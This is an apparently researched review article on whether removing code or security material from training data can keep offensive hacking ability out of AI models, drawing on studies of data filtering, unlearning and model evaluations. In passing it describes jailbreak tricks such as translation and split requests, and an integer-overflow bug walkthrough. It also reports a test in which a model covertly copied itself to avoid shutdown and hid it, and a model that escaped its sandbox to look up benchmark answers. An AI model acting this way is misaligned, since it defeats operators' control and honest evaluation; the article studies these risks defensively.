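# Can removing code from training data reliably withhold offensive cyber capability?

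## How models learn to program and to hack, and what could be left out

Data exclusion means keeping chosen material out of an AI model's training text so that the model never learns from it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used an automatic classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained new models without it. Some people propose doing the same for computer hacking, reasoning that a model that has never read program code, or has never read about computer security, should be a poor hacker.

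No published experiment has removed all code, or all security text, from a capable model's training data and then measured how well the model hacks. The evidence on the proposal is therefore mostly indirect, and judging it requires some knowledge of how models learn to program.

### Where code enters training

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers in stages.

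Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use as an assistant.

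Post-training turns that raw model into a product. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then trains it by trial and error. In this second stage, the model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and the developer's training software adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Programming suits this stage unusually well because a computer can run the model's program and check the result without a human grader.

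Fine-tuning here means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The developer and anyone else with the weights can do it. The weights of an open-weight model are free to download, so anyone with the necessary hardware can fine-tune it.

Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these details for Beam, an open-weight model built for coding and for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools and little supervision. Code made up 35% of its 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, slightly more than ordinary English web pages did. Training passed over the code about 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for the English web pages. The code came from source files in software repositories, notebooks (working documents that mix code with notes) and web pages about programming.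 This mix of sources is typical. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists the repository site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow among the places where models learn programming.

Textbooks are a less obvious source of code. Reflection AI used text recognition to convert large numbers of PDF documents, preserving code, equations and tables. The company processed these documents with its science material, separately from its code corpus, so the 35% figure probably understates how much code Beam was trained on.

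Reflection AI added a shorter stage, midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. In the first part of midtraining, 45% of the data taught coding skills through contest problems, software engineering tasks reconstructed from the history of real GitHub projects, and command-line work. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model practiced on nearly one million tasks for rewards. A typical software task gave the model an incomplete project and a written description of the change wanted. A separate program then ran tests the model had not seen, and the model earned the reward if its work passed. The tests had to fail on the original project and pass with the correct change.

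Beam is a coding model, so its proportions of code may be higher than most models'. Still, a developer who wanted a model without code would have to intervene at each of these stages, and would give up about a third of the pretraining data before dealing with the harder cases.

### What hacking consists of

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in computer systems, turn them into working attacks and complete an intrusion. Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, from choosing a target to stealing or destroying something. Four abilities matter when deciding what to leave out of training, and they depend on code to very different degrees.

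A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In a classic example, a program reserves space for 100 characters and never checks whether the input is longer, so a long input spills over into memory it should not reach. An attacker who has the source code can look for such mistakes by reading it, and AI models are good at this. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working with conventional security tools found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Bengio and colleagues attribute models' skill at finding flaws in public code to the large training datasets available for it. Excluding code from training data is meant to remove that source of skill.

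Attackers often have no source code and must probe a running system from outside, sending odd inputs and interpreting the responses. According to the same report, good results on tasks with source code do not reliably carry over to this setting. Probing requires less code reading, but it still requires a sense of how programs behave when they go wrong, and a model could learn some of that from prose.

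Writing an exploit is the step that depends most heavily on code. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to make the system do what its owner forbids. The attacker has to write a precise input or a small program, run it, and correct it when it fails. This is a separate skill from finding flaws. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came close to the company's most capable model, Mythos 5, at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind it at turning them into exploits.

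Once inside a network, an intruder moves from machine to machine, collects passwords and tries to stay unnoticed, mostly by typing commands. These commands are a kind of code, but the texts that teach them are manuals and guides for system administrators, who use the same commands. Reflection AI lists system administration and cybersecurity side by side among the jobs a model can do through a command line. The weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues found in AI-run intrusions in early 2026 had little to do with code. Models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. These are planning failures, and general improvements in agentic work tend to fix them whether or not anyone has removed security text from the training data.

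Deceiving people requires no code. Phishing messages use persuasive writing to trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Bengio and colleagues leave such methods outside the scope of their chapter on cyberattacks and include them only for comparison, but they judge it very likely that AI has contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes. Filtering out code or security text would not remove this ability, because it relies on general writing skill, and developers want their models to write well.

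Much of the preparation for an attack is ordinary reading too. The real misuse cases in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) include research on publicly reported vulnerabilities and on the staff of a target organisation. The framework's experts also estimated the relative resources each phase of past attacks required, in order to find the bottlenecks. According to the framework, an attacker who cannot get through a bottleneck is stuck, however easy the other phases have become. This helps the case for exclusion, because it would not need to remove everything on the list above. Taking away exploit writing alone could matter a good deal, at least against attackers who cannot write exploits themselves.

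### Three kinds of exclusion

Proposals to exclude material from training differ mainly in how much they remove. Full code exclusion removes all program code and all text about programming. Security-only exclusion removes material on vulnerabilities, exploits and attack tools, but keeps ordinary code. Task exclusion keeps all the training text and removes only the cyber exercises from the model's practice tasks. The table shows what would happen to six documents under each proposal.

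| Document | Full code exclusion | Security-only exclusion | Task exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file of an open-source web server | removed | kept | kept |
| Textbook chapter on how programs use memory | removed | kept | kept |
| Write-up of a flaw with a working exploit | removed | removed | kept |
| Plain-English warning about a flaw, with no code | unclear | removed | kept |
| Graded exercise in breaking into a test machine | removed | removed | removed |
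| Novel about a confidence trickster | kept | kept | kept |

Full code exclusion has the clearest boundary of the three options, though the plain-English warning is still hard to classify. It is also the only option that gives up programming ability, which many customers buy these models for. Nobody has reported training a leading model this way.

Beam is a real example of security-only exclusion. Reflection AI says it excluded "exploit corpora, malware source, and operational tradecraft" from the model's training data, where tradecraft means the working habits of intruders. It then gave Beam 50 hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular, and Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones, about half of the medium ones and a few of the hard ones. This is evidence that a model can have some hacking ability despite this kind of exclusion. It does not show how much effect the exclusion had, because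 Reflection AI reports no comparison model trained with the excluded material and does not say how much it removed.

The line between security material and ordinary code is also inherently blurry, because fixes for security flaws enter a project's public history as ordinary code. From a change that adds a missing length check, a careful reader can learn where the check was missing and why it mattered. Beam's midtraining used project histories of this kind, and a filter aimed at exploit write-ups would not target them.

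Anthropic describes task exclusion for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". The model may have read many exploit write-ups, but it has not practised on graded attacks. The developer gives up little, since code and general text stay in the training data. However, ordinary exercises can train hacking skills by accident. Reflection AI discovered that some of its command-line tasks involved compiled programs that the model was not supposed to take apart, but could. This is reverse engineering, a basic skill of vulnerability research. The company treated the problem as a defect in task quality, and a developer screening for cyber exercises could easily have missed those tasks.

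Reinforcement learning on some tasks can also improve a model's performance on others. Beam's developer temporarily left all search and browsing tasks out of its reinforcement learning. During that long stretch, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. Browsing is only a proxy for hacking here, and the gain might be smaller for a skill as specialized as writing exploits.

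### How filters work, and how code gets past them

A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, so they have to be sorted automatically. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing biology text relevant to biological weapons from training data, describes a common filter design in detail. A filter for code and security text would work in much the same way.

The part that takes little compute is a blocklist of terms typical of the target domain, the subject the researchers wanted their own model not to master. They used a language model to extract the terms from 24,453 documents on that subject, and a program then searched every document in the corpus for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went into the training data without further filtering.

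The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to the target domain. *Deep Ignorance* trained its classifier on 198,184 labelled examples. The filter removes a document when the classifier's estimate, *p*, exceeds a threshold, *t*. Running the classifier took under 1% of the computation used to train the language model.

The difficulty is in choosing the threshold *t*, because a lower threshold catches more of the target documents but also removes more harmless ones. In the later part of training, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed 9.36% of documents on its own. Adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which filtered out writing about hostile AI, faced the same trade-off. Its blocklist had to catch all 230 examples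 in a hand-labelled test set while removing less than 10% of the training data. The resulting list also caught documents about software, ecology and military matters. Catching all 230 labelled examples is also weak evidence that the list would catch unlabelled ones.

The best-known rule against code is much cruder than any of this. Google researchers built C4, a corpus of about 750 gigabytes of English web text, for the paper that introduced their T5 model, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They tried to filter out source code because they wanted clean prose and thought code was unlikely to help with their tasks, not for safety reasons. They removed every page that contained a curly bracket, since the character appears in many programming languages and hardly ever in natural text.

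Two more of their rules removed code. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, which few lines of code do, and deleted any line containing the word "Javascript".

Together these rules remove a great deal, but it is still easy to write code that passes them. The Python statement `name = "Alice"` has no curly bracket, contains three words (the minimum for a line) and ends in a quotation mark, so it stays if the page around it has at least five sentences. Pages that explain in plain English how a sorting procedure works or why a program crashed also stay. The rules do remove a page of school mathematics that contains the set {1, 2, 3}.

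Reflection AI has measured a similar effect on a modern corpus. It tested a standard set of web-cleaning rules, designed for prose, on web pages it had selected for code, mathematics and science. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group. They would therefore discard most of the code a developer might want to keep, but the 12 to 20% left is still a large amount for a developer trying to remove code.

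A purpose-built classifier would do better, but like the simple rules, it would classify whole documents, so a long article with a short program in the middle may score as prose. Labeling pages by subject can also hide code unintentionally. Reflection AI scored each web page for mathematics, then code, then science, and filed it under the first subject whose threshold it passed. A page on numerical methods full of working programs would be filed under mathematics, and would remain if a developer deleted everything labeled "code". Code can also enter through midtraining, where Reflection AI used written programs to do the calculations in some of its science problems.

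Even an excellent filter would leave a lot of code in a large corpus. Beam's corpus held about 3.6 trillion distinct tokens of code, so a filter that caught 99% of them would leave about 36 billion. The baseline model in the T5 paper trained on about 34 billion tokens of text in total. Experiments would have to show whether that much scattered code is enough to teach a model to program, but there is some precedent. Before OpenAI trained Codex specifically to write code, developers of general models were surprised to find that their models could already do it.

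### What "reliably" means

Whether excluding training data reliably withholds a capability depends on who is trying to obtain it. There are three cases, and a method can succeed in one and fail in another.

In the mildest case, the developer runs the model on its own computers and the user can only send prompts. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Excluding the material from training should leave the model with nothing harmful to reveal, but users can supply the missing text themselves. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions on the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A fair test therefore has to allow the user documents and tools as well as clever wording.

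A person who holds the weights can do much more. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and they cannot see how it is used. The holder can fine-tune the model on exactly the material the developer left out, and with enough data and computation this can restore the capability. Exclusion is reliable against this person if bringing the filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one takes more data, computation or money than he has, or more than he would need to get the same help elsewhere.

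The hardest case is one in which the model itself acts against its operators, for instance by resisting shutdown or copying itself to a machine they do not control. While working, a model may have a command line, web access and a lot of time. Leaving material out of its training then works only if the model cannot fill the gap by looking things up, or by writing programs and learning from what happens when it runs them.

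Some of what operators fear, such as a model breaking a rule against copying itself elsewhere, would not require hacking. In one of Reflection AI's test scenarios, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down permanently before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that a copy could complete the work. It had typically acknowledged beforehand that the rules forbade the export, and it never disclosed what it had done.

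## The case for leaving out code or security material

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it, by teaching the model to refuse or by trying to erase that knowledge. Supporters of excluding code or security text from training think both methods come too late.

### The argument from ignorance

A model that refuses a request still has the relevant knowledge in its weights. Bengio and colleagues list ways users have got past refusals. Users have written a request in Morse code, translated it into Swahili, or split it between conversations, asking in one how to get at a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together. One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist the older tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

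Someone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away instead of using tricks to get around them. EleutherAI, one of the research groups that ran *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in its post on the study that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. The earlier safeguards that *Deep Ignorance* reviews failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, each step a small adjustment to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* borrows an explanation from Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leave it intact underneath, so a little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper.

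Unlearning is further training that pushes a model away from a chosen subject, with the aim of erasing what it knows. Fabien Roger and Aghyad Deeb tested whether it does so, in an experiment Roger describes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). They took unrelated facts, such as invented birthdays of invented people, and used unlearning on all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and asked it about the rest. One invented birthday gives no clue to another, so a model that answered correctly must have kept the answer through unlearning. No method they tried came close to halving the model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Roger concluded that unlearning was "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

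Newer work still starts from this premise. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, write that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, while filtering the pretraining data resists it better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, object to methods applied after pretraining on the same grounds. The experiments in both papers were on medical knowledge, so they support the general argument without testing it on hacking.

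If developers can't reliably hide or erase knowledge, the remaining option is never to teach it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2025–2026), his running thread on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien argued in 2025 that even a model with all its refusals removed is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about. His co-author Stephen Casper went further in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because by O'Brien's own account the filtered models did improve when the team fine-tuned them on the missing subject, although they stayed well below the unfiltered one. The study supports the narrower claim that the knowledge is hard to restore.

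Roger applies the argument to a model that works against its operators. He would withhold known classes of software vulnerability from such a model, even though he thinks it could probably rediscover them given enough time. He assumes that the operators read the model's written reasoning, where a long effort at rediscovery would be visible. He also describes a version in which the developer plants false facts. If a model has learned a hundred ways out of a data centre and ninety are fake, each attempt carries a large risk of exposure. Planting false facts is hard to do well in practice. *Deep Ignorance* tested mixing false biology into training and found no convincing gain over filtering alone.

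Supporters also value ignorance because outsiders can check it. A model that refuses may still know the answer. If a model seems not to know, an evaluator can repeat Roger and Deeb's test, which trains the model on some of the missing facts and checks whether it can then answer held-back questions about the rest. The test suits birthdays, since learning one doesn't help a model work out another, but it suits hacking less well. Learning one kind of exploit helps with the next, so a good score on the held-back questions might reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

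### Leaving out all code

The broadest version of the proposal appeared in a reply to O'Brien's 2025 post. The commenter wished that developers would filter out "all data about programming/hacking/coding to reduce escape risks", meaning the risk that a model gets out of its operators' control. The commenter expected a superintelligent system to escape anyway, but hoped filtering would allow more time to stop a dangerous system that was not yet superintelligent.

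The reply is only a few sentences long and omits its reasoning, but the steps are easy to fill in. To escape from a well-guarded computer, a model has to find a weakness, write something that exploits it, and get itself running on another machine. All three steps are programming or close to it, and removing security text addresses the first two at most. A filter on exploits would not have stopped Beam from copying itself, but a filter on all code might have, if it had left the model unable to use a command line.

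The same reader doubted that anyone would leave code out of training data, because coding ability is one of the main economic reasons for building these models. The reader saw no realistic way for policy to change that.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed another way of limiting what a model learns. Under his "STEM AI" proposal, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. Without a detailed picture of human behaviour, the model should be much worse at deceiving people. Like code exclusion, STEM AI withholds the whole subject behind an ability that a dangerous plan would need, but that subject is human behaviour, and the model might still be an excellent programmer.

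Hubinger's doubts about his own idea apply fairly well to leaving out code. He worried that a model limited to permitted subjects could still build another model without that limit. He thought the restriction might massively limit the system's usefulness, though he allowed that advances in something like protein folding could make up for it. He also pointed out that a model without knowledge of people could not help researchers align later systems with human wishes. A model without knowledge of code would have a similar limitation, since much safety research consists of running experiments on computers. O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that he gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that automate his experiments.

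*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) offers a more hopeful view of the trade-off. It argues that although an AI that knows nothing is very safe but useless, developers could currently gain a lot of safety with almost no loss of general ability. The paper concerns removing text about how models work inside and how researchers catch misbehaving ones, which is presumably a small part of any corpus. It is hard to believe that removing all code, about a third of the pretraining data in Beam's case, would reduce general ability as little.

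### Leaving out security material only

ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, made a detailed case for the narrower option in *On excluding dangerous information from training* (2023). The essay names the material to remove, and the author explains in the comments which parts an ordinary programmer can do without.

| Material to remove | Example | Does a programmer need it, in the author's view? |
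|---|---|---|
| Particular known flaws | Every entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities | No |
| Types of flaw | Heap overflow, in which data spills past the memory set aside for it | Yes, for the common types |
| Built-in defences | Address space layout randomisation, which shuffles a program's position in memory | No, because compilers and operating systems handle them |
| Attack techniques | Return-oriented programming, which assembles an attack from pieces of the target's own code | No |
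| Tools | Metasploit, a kit for carrying out attacks | Mostly not |

The author calls two further candidates "more debatable": the source code of heavily attacked software, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic, and technical accounts of real intrusions.

ShayBenMoshe thinks that all this is easy to detect and that a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier would be enough, but the essay reports no trial of one. *RedSage* (2026) provides some support. It describes a language model built to be good at cybersecurity, whose developers trained a small classifier to pull security text out of a large collection of web pages. With some general text mixed in, the result was about 52 million documents and 46.8 billion tokens. So a classifier can find security text in bulk, but finding nearly all of it is harder. The RedSage developers did not need to try, because missing a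 page did little harm to their model, whereas a page that a safety filter misses ends up in the training data.

The essay responds that models need many examples of a thing to learn it, so a filter could let a modest share of the material through and still be mostly effective. That is a reasonable guess about the models of 2023. The filter's effectiveness also depends on what gets through, since a hundred scattered news reports of break-ins teach a model less than one good textbook.

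The rest of the essay argues that little would be lost by removing the material. Most legitimate users never ask for help with an exploit, and ShayBenMoshe considers the subject narrow and self-contained enough to remove without making the model noticeably worse at anything else. Professional security testers and armed forces could train specialised models. Careful developers might therefore filter voluntarily, others might follow once good filtering tools existed, and regulators could use such filtering as an easy first test of rules on training data. The prediction about voluntary adoption has partly held up, as Beam shows.

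The essay sets aside superintelligence and does not offer exclusion as a solution to the alignment problem. A model could still get around the gap by looking up the missing material or reinventing the techniques, but the author expected both to come later than the other dangers. Models can now search the web and work at a command line for hours, so the first workaround has arrived sooner than the argument allows for.

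O'Brien wants the same thing for a different reason. He told the reader who proposed removing all code that he was interested in filtering out offensive cyber knowledge "without compromising non-security software engineering skills". Many of the measures researchers propose for controlling an untrustworthy model are computer security measures, and a model that knows less about breaking security should find them harder to defeat. He granted that separating the two kinds of knowledge might be difficult, but said he had once thought the same about biology. The biology result is encouraging, but his team measured it with exam-style questions. An equivalent result for hacking would require the model to fail at breaking into systems while still being able to write software.

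### How much to leave out

Those who would leave out all code and those who would leave out only security material both argue that a model can't use what it never learned, but they disagree about the downsides. A commenter on ShayBenMoshe's essay argued for the broader exclusion. The commenter predicted that a model that can program but knows nothing about security will write insecure code, some users will put that code on the internet without a competent review, and attackers will take over the machines that run it. Ideally, the model would warn users of its ignorance, but the commenter did not expect them to listen. Never training on code, which the commenter called "even more extreme", would avoid the problem because the model would not appear to solve programming tasks.

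ShayBenMoshe replied that writing safe code and attacking other people's code take quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them. They don't need a catalogue of last year's vulnerabilities, which mainly helps people attack unpatched systems. ShayBenMoshe accepts that lessons about common vulnerabilities should probably stay in the training data, at least for models that complete code. A classifier would then have to divide security material by purpose, separating pages that teach readers to prevent a heap overflow from pages that teach them to cause one, even though both use mostly the same vocabulary.

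A research review by Bengio and colleagues gives some support to filtering broadly. They judge that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. They add that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produces a model's abilities. Their evidence for broad domains is *Deep Ignorance*, so their judgement applies to code and security only by analogy.

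*Deep Ignorance* also suggests a possible reason for the difference. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. O'Brien and his co-authors suspect that a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text, while precise technical facts come from a small subset of documents and can be removed along with them.

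Neither proposal fits that explanation well. Code is a broad domain, but it makes up much more than a small subset of documents. Security text is a small subset and its facts are precise, but much of what a hacker does with those facts is ordinary programming and patient debugging, which the narrower filter deliberately leaves intact. Roger thinks no removal of information can work when a developer wants a model to help students with practice hacking contests, because the same knowledge lets the model help a criminal.

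One way to soften the dispute is to give only some users access to the sensitive knowledge. Roger suggests training a base model without it, then building versions for particular uses, with knowledge of vulnerabilities only in those for cyber defence. *Deep Ignorance* describes a cheaper variant for models that stay on the developer's computers: keep one filtered model, and let only trusted users connect it to a library of the sensitive material. Both ideas depend on deciding whom to trust, and neither works once the weights are public.

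### What the case depends on

The case for exclusion rests on several claims of fact, and an experiment could show any of them to be false.

- A filter can catch so much of the relevant material that the remainder is too little to learn from.
- The model does not pick up the missing skill elsewhere, for instance from mathematics or from practice on other tasks during post-training.
- Putting the knowledge back costs more than an attacker can afford. For security this is doubtful from the start, since the RedSage developers gathered much of their material from the public web.
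- A model that lacks the knowledge cannot make up for it with documents and tools while it works.
- The model remains useful enough that developers will accept the loss.

O'Brien no longer relies on the claims about attackers for open-weight models. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for these models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or paste it into the prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and he worries that his own paper was too optimistic.

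## The case that exclusion will not hold

There are four main arguments against relying on exclusion. A capable model could work out the missing knowledge or look it up. Anyone who holds the weights could train it back in. And hacking may be mostly a skill that models pick up from ordinary programming, which would leave no separate body of text to remove. O'Brien changed his mind about open-weight models because of the arguments about lookup and retraining, and readers of his posts raised the argument that a model could work out the knowledge itself.

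### Working out what is missing

Under O'Brien's 2025 post, a commenter asked whether his team had tried asking its questions indirectly. A filtered model might fail on "how do I build a bomb?" and still answer a question about a compact device that releases a lot of energy in every direction in under a second, since general physics and chemistry might be enough. The commenter thought the only ways to prevent this were to remove all the physics and chemistry or to weaken the model's reasoning. Either would spoil the model for other work, because the abilities it would use to rebuild the harmful knowledge are the same ones that make it useful elsewhere. Another reader thought a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very smart.

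The same could happen with software. If a model knows how programs use memory and what happens when one writes past the end of the space it reserved, it has much of what it needs to realise that a carefully chosen input could take over the program. The people who first worked that out had no guide. Ordinary text also contains hints. For example, a compiler manual that explains why the compiler shuffles the layout of memory reveals roughly which attack the shuffling prevents.

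Reconstruction is therefore a serious problem for security-only exclusion, which leaves that programming knowledge in place. It is a weaker objection to full code exclusion, the commenter's drastic remedy applied to software, because removing the whole surrounding subject leaves the model little to rebuild from.

Whether exclusion holds depends largely on how well the model reasons. The commenter conceded that reconstruction resembles innovation, which language models had been bad at and might never manage. That doubt was reasonable in 2025, but developers now train models to find things out by experiment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a test in which K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model announced in October 2026, got a simulated human to walk. When changing the reward did not improve the arm movements, the model probed the simulator. This is weak evidence because it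 is a single example chosen by the company, but a model that works this way does not have to deduce an attack from first principles. It can try things on a running program and see what breaks.

Supporters of exclusion can point to experiments on small models, in which Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. If larger models were better at filling the gap, the effect should have shrunk. But K3.1 Pro is well over a thousand times that size, and a model can check a program by running it, which it can't do with a drug dose. The reconstruction argument would be seriously weakened if a large reasoning model trained without security text still fell as far behind an unfiltered one as the small models did, even when given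 a computer and plenty of time, but no web access.

Reconstruction can help even someone who can only send prompts, because the model does the reasoning, but that person has to know roughly what to ask for. A model acting against its operators doesn't need anyone to ask. Supporters of exclusion reply, as Roger did, that reconstruction takes time and that operators who read the model's reasoning may notice it.

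### Looking it up

Even if a filter worked perfectly, much of what it removed would still be on the public web, where a model with a search tool could read it during an attack. Looking this material up takes less ability than reconstructing it, because the model only has to understand a document and apply it to the target system.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used biology passages given in the prompt. The paper responded to this problem in a footnote, arguing that a language model adds little for an attacker who has a search tool, because the attacker could simply search. O'Brien has since withdrawn this argument, which he blames on thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. A chatbot that explains a web page saves an attacker some reading, but an agent that reads the page, writes the exploit, runs it and corrects it until it works does most of the attacker's job.

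A developer who runs the model on its own computers can restrict searches and monitor what the model reads. Filtering adds to these controls because the model has to look up what it would otherwise remember, and a monitor can check each request. This answers a possible objection that filtering adds nothing, since controls good enough to stop a model from using what it looks up would also stop it from using what it remembers. But once the weights are released, the developer can no longer enforce the restrictions or the monitoring.

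A model working against its operators might also go online for the hacking knowledge it lacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. A model could fetch an exploit the same way. Blocking web access prevents this only if the model can't get past the block, and its lack of hacking skill was supposed to ensure that.

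A fair test would give a model trained without code and a model trained with it the same documents, the same tools and the same machines to attack. If the model trained without code stayed far behind, reading about a subject when needed would be a poor substitute for training on it, and the argument that a model can look up what was excluded would be much weaker.

### Teaching it back

A person who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material. A model acting against its operators could do so only if it obtained its own weights and enough computing power to train them. Fine-tuning is the most direct of the four objections when the concern is people who hold the weights.

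The argument assumes that the attacker has data, hardware and some expertise. The data is easy to find, but the hardware is harder to get, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and retraining a model that size takes far more computing power than most criminals own. However, a single well-funded group could retrain the model once and upload the result for everyone else.

Supporters reply that exclusion only has to make offensive capability harder to obtain, and the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* did resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. For hacking, though, that difficulty also depends on what else an attacker can download. According to Constantin, the filtered K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%. An attacker who trusts those figures would use DeepSeek's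 model instead of trying to restore what was filtered out of K3.1 Pro.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks the two models in the opposite order. Its Cyber Index gives K3.1 Pro 64% and an October version of V4.1 Flash 57% (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Whichever ranking is right, an attacker can use a comparable model, so filtering at one company withholds fairly little.

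Researchers could test the restoration argument by retraining a filtered model on the budget of a serious criminal group. If the retrained model were still less capable at offensive cyber tasks than the best unfiltered model that anyone can download, exclusion would have held against attackers with that budget.

### Hacking as a skill

Finding vulnerabilities is largely a matter of working out why programs fail, and every programmer practises that, for example when a photo-sharing site crashes after people upload certain pictures. This casts doubt on a premise of the arguments so far, that offensive skill is distinct enough from ordinary programming to be removed.

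| Step | A programmer fixing the crash | An attacker looking for a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtains a picture that crashes the program | Makes odd pictures until one crashes the program |
| 2 | Cuts the file down to the few bytes that matter | Does the same |
| 3 | Uses a debugger and sees the program write past the end of its reserved memory | Does the same |
| 4 | Traces the mistake to the width and height stated in the file | Does the same, and notes that whoever makes the file chooses those numbers |
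| 5 | Builds a test picture that triggers the fault every time | Does the same |
| 6 | Adds a check on the picture's size | Works out what the extra data overwrites and how to use that |

The fault in step 4 is an arithmetic error. To decide how much memory to reserve, the program multiplies the picture's width by its height by four bytes per pixel and stores the result as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high needs 4,295,229,440 bytes, so the stored number wraps round to 262,144. The program reserves that many bytes and then tries to write more than four billion into them. Ordinary programming manuals explain how numbers wrap round, and a filter for security text would probably not remove those manuals.

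The two jobs differ from step 6 onward, where exploit writing begins. One reply in O'Brien's thread points out that exploit writing may require chaining several pieces together correctly, often without feedback along the way, whereas debugging usually gives feedback at every step. Specialised training material is therefore most likely to make a difference in exploit writing.

Kimi K3 at first seemed to show that a model can be strong in general but weak at offensive cyber tasks. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government evaluators found it well behind the leading models at developing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connected the gap with distillation, which means training one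 model on another's outputs. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If those outputs contained little hacking, K3 might be weak at hacking because it saw little of it in training. That would support the case for excluding code, but it is conjecture and depends on the official's accusation being true.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap less to a lack of basic security knowledge than to difficulty keeping a long operation coherent and adapting to setbacks. General practice on long tasks might fix these weaknesses, along with the planning failures seen in AI-run intrusions.

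The release of K3.1 Pro then came closer to a test of exclusion. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up post-training, and traced the rise to security material in its midtraining data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to produce an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose.

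A version trained on unfiltered data solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and the released, filtered model solved 81.0%. Constantin reports that K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. O'Brien called Moonshot's filtering results "pretty weak". Independent tests also found large gains. Franzen reports that the Cyber Index score rose from 41% for K3 to 64% for K3.1 Pro, while the score on a general test of command-line work rose from 13% to 67%.

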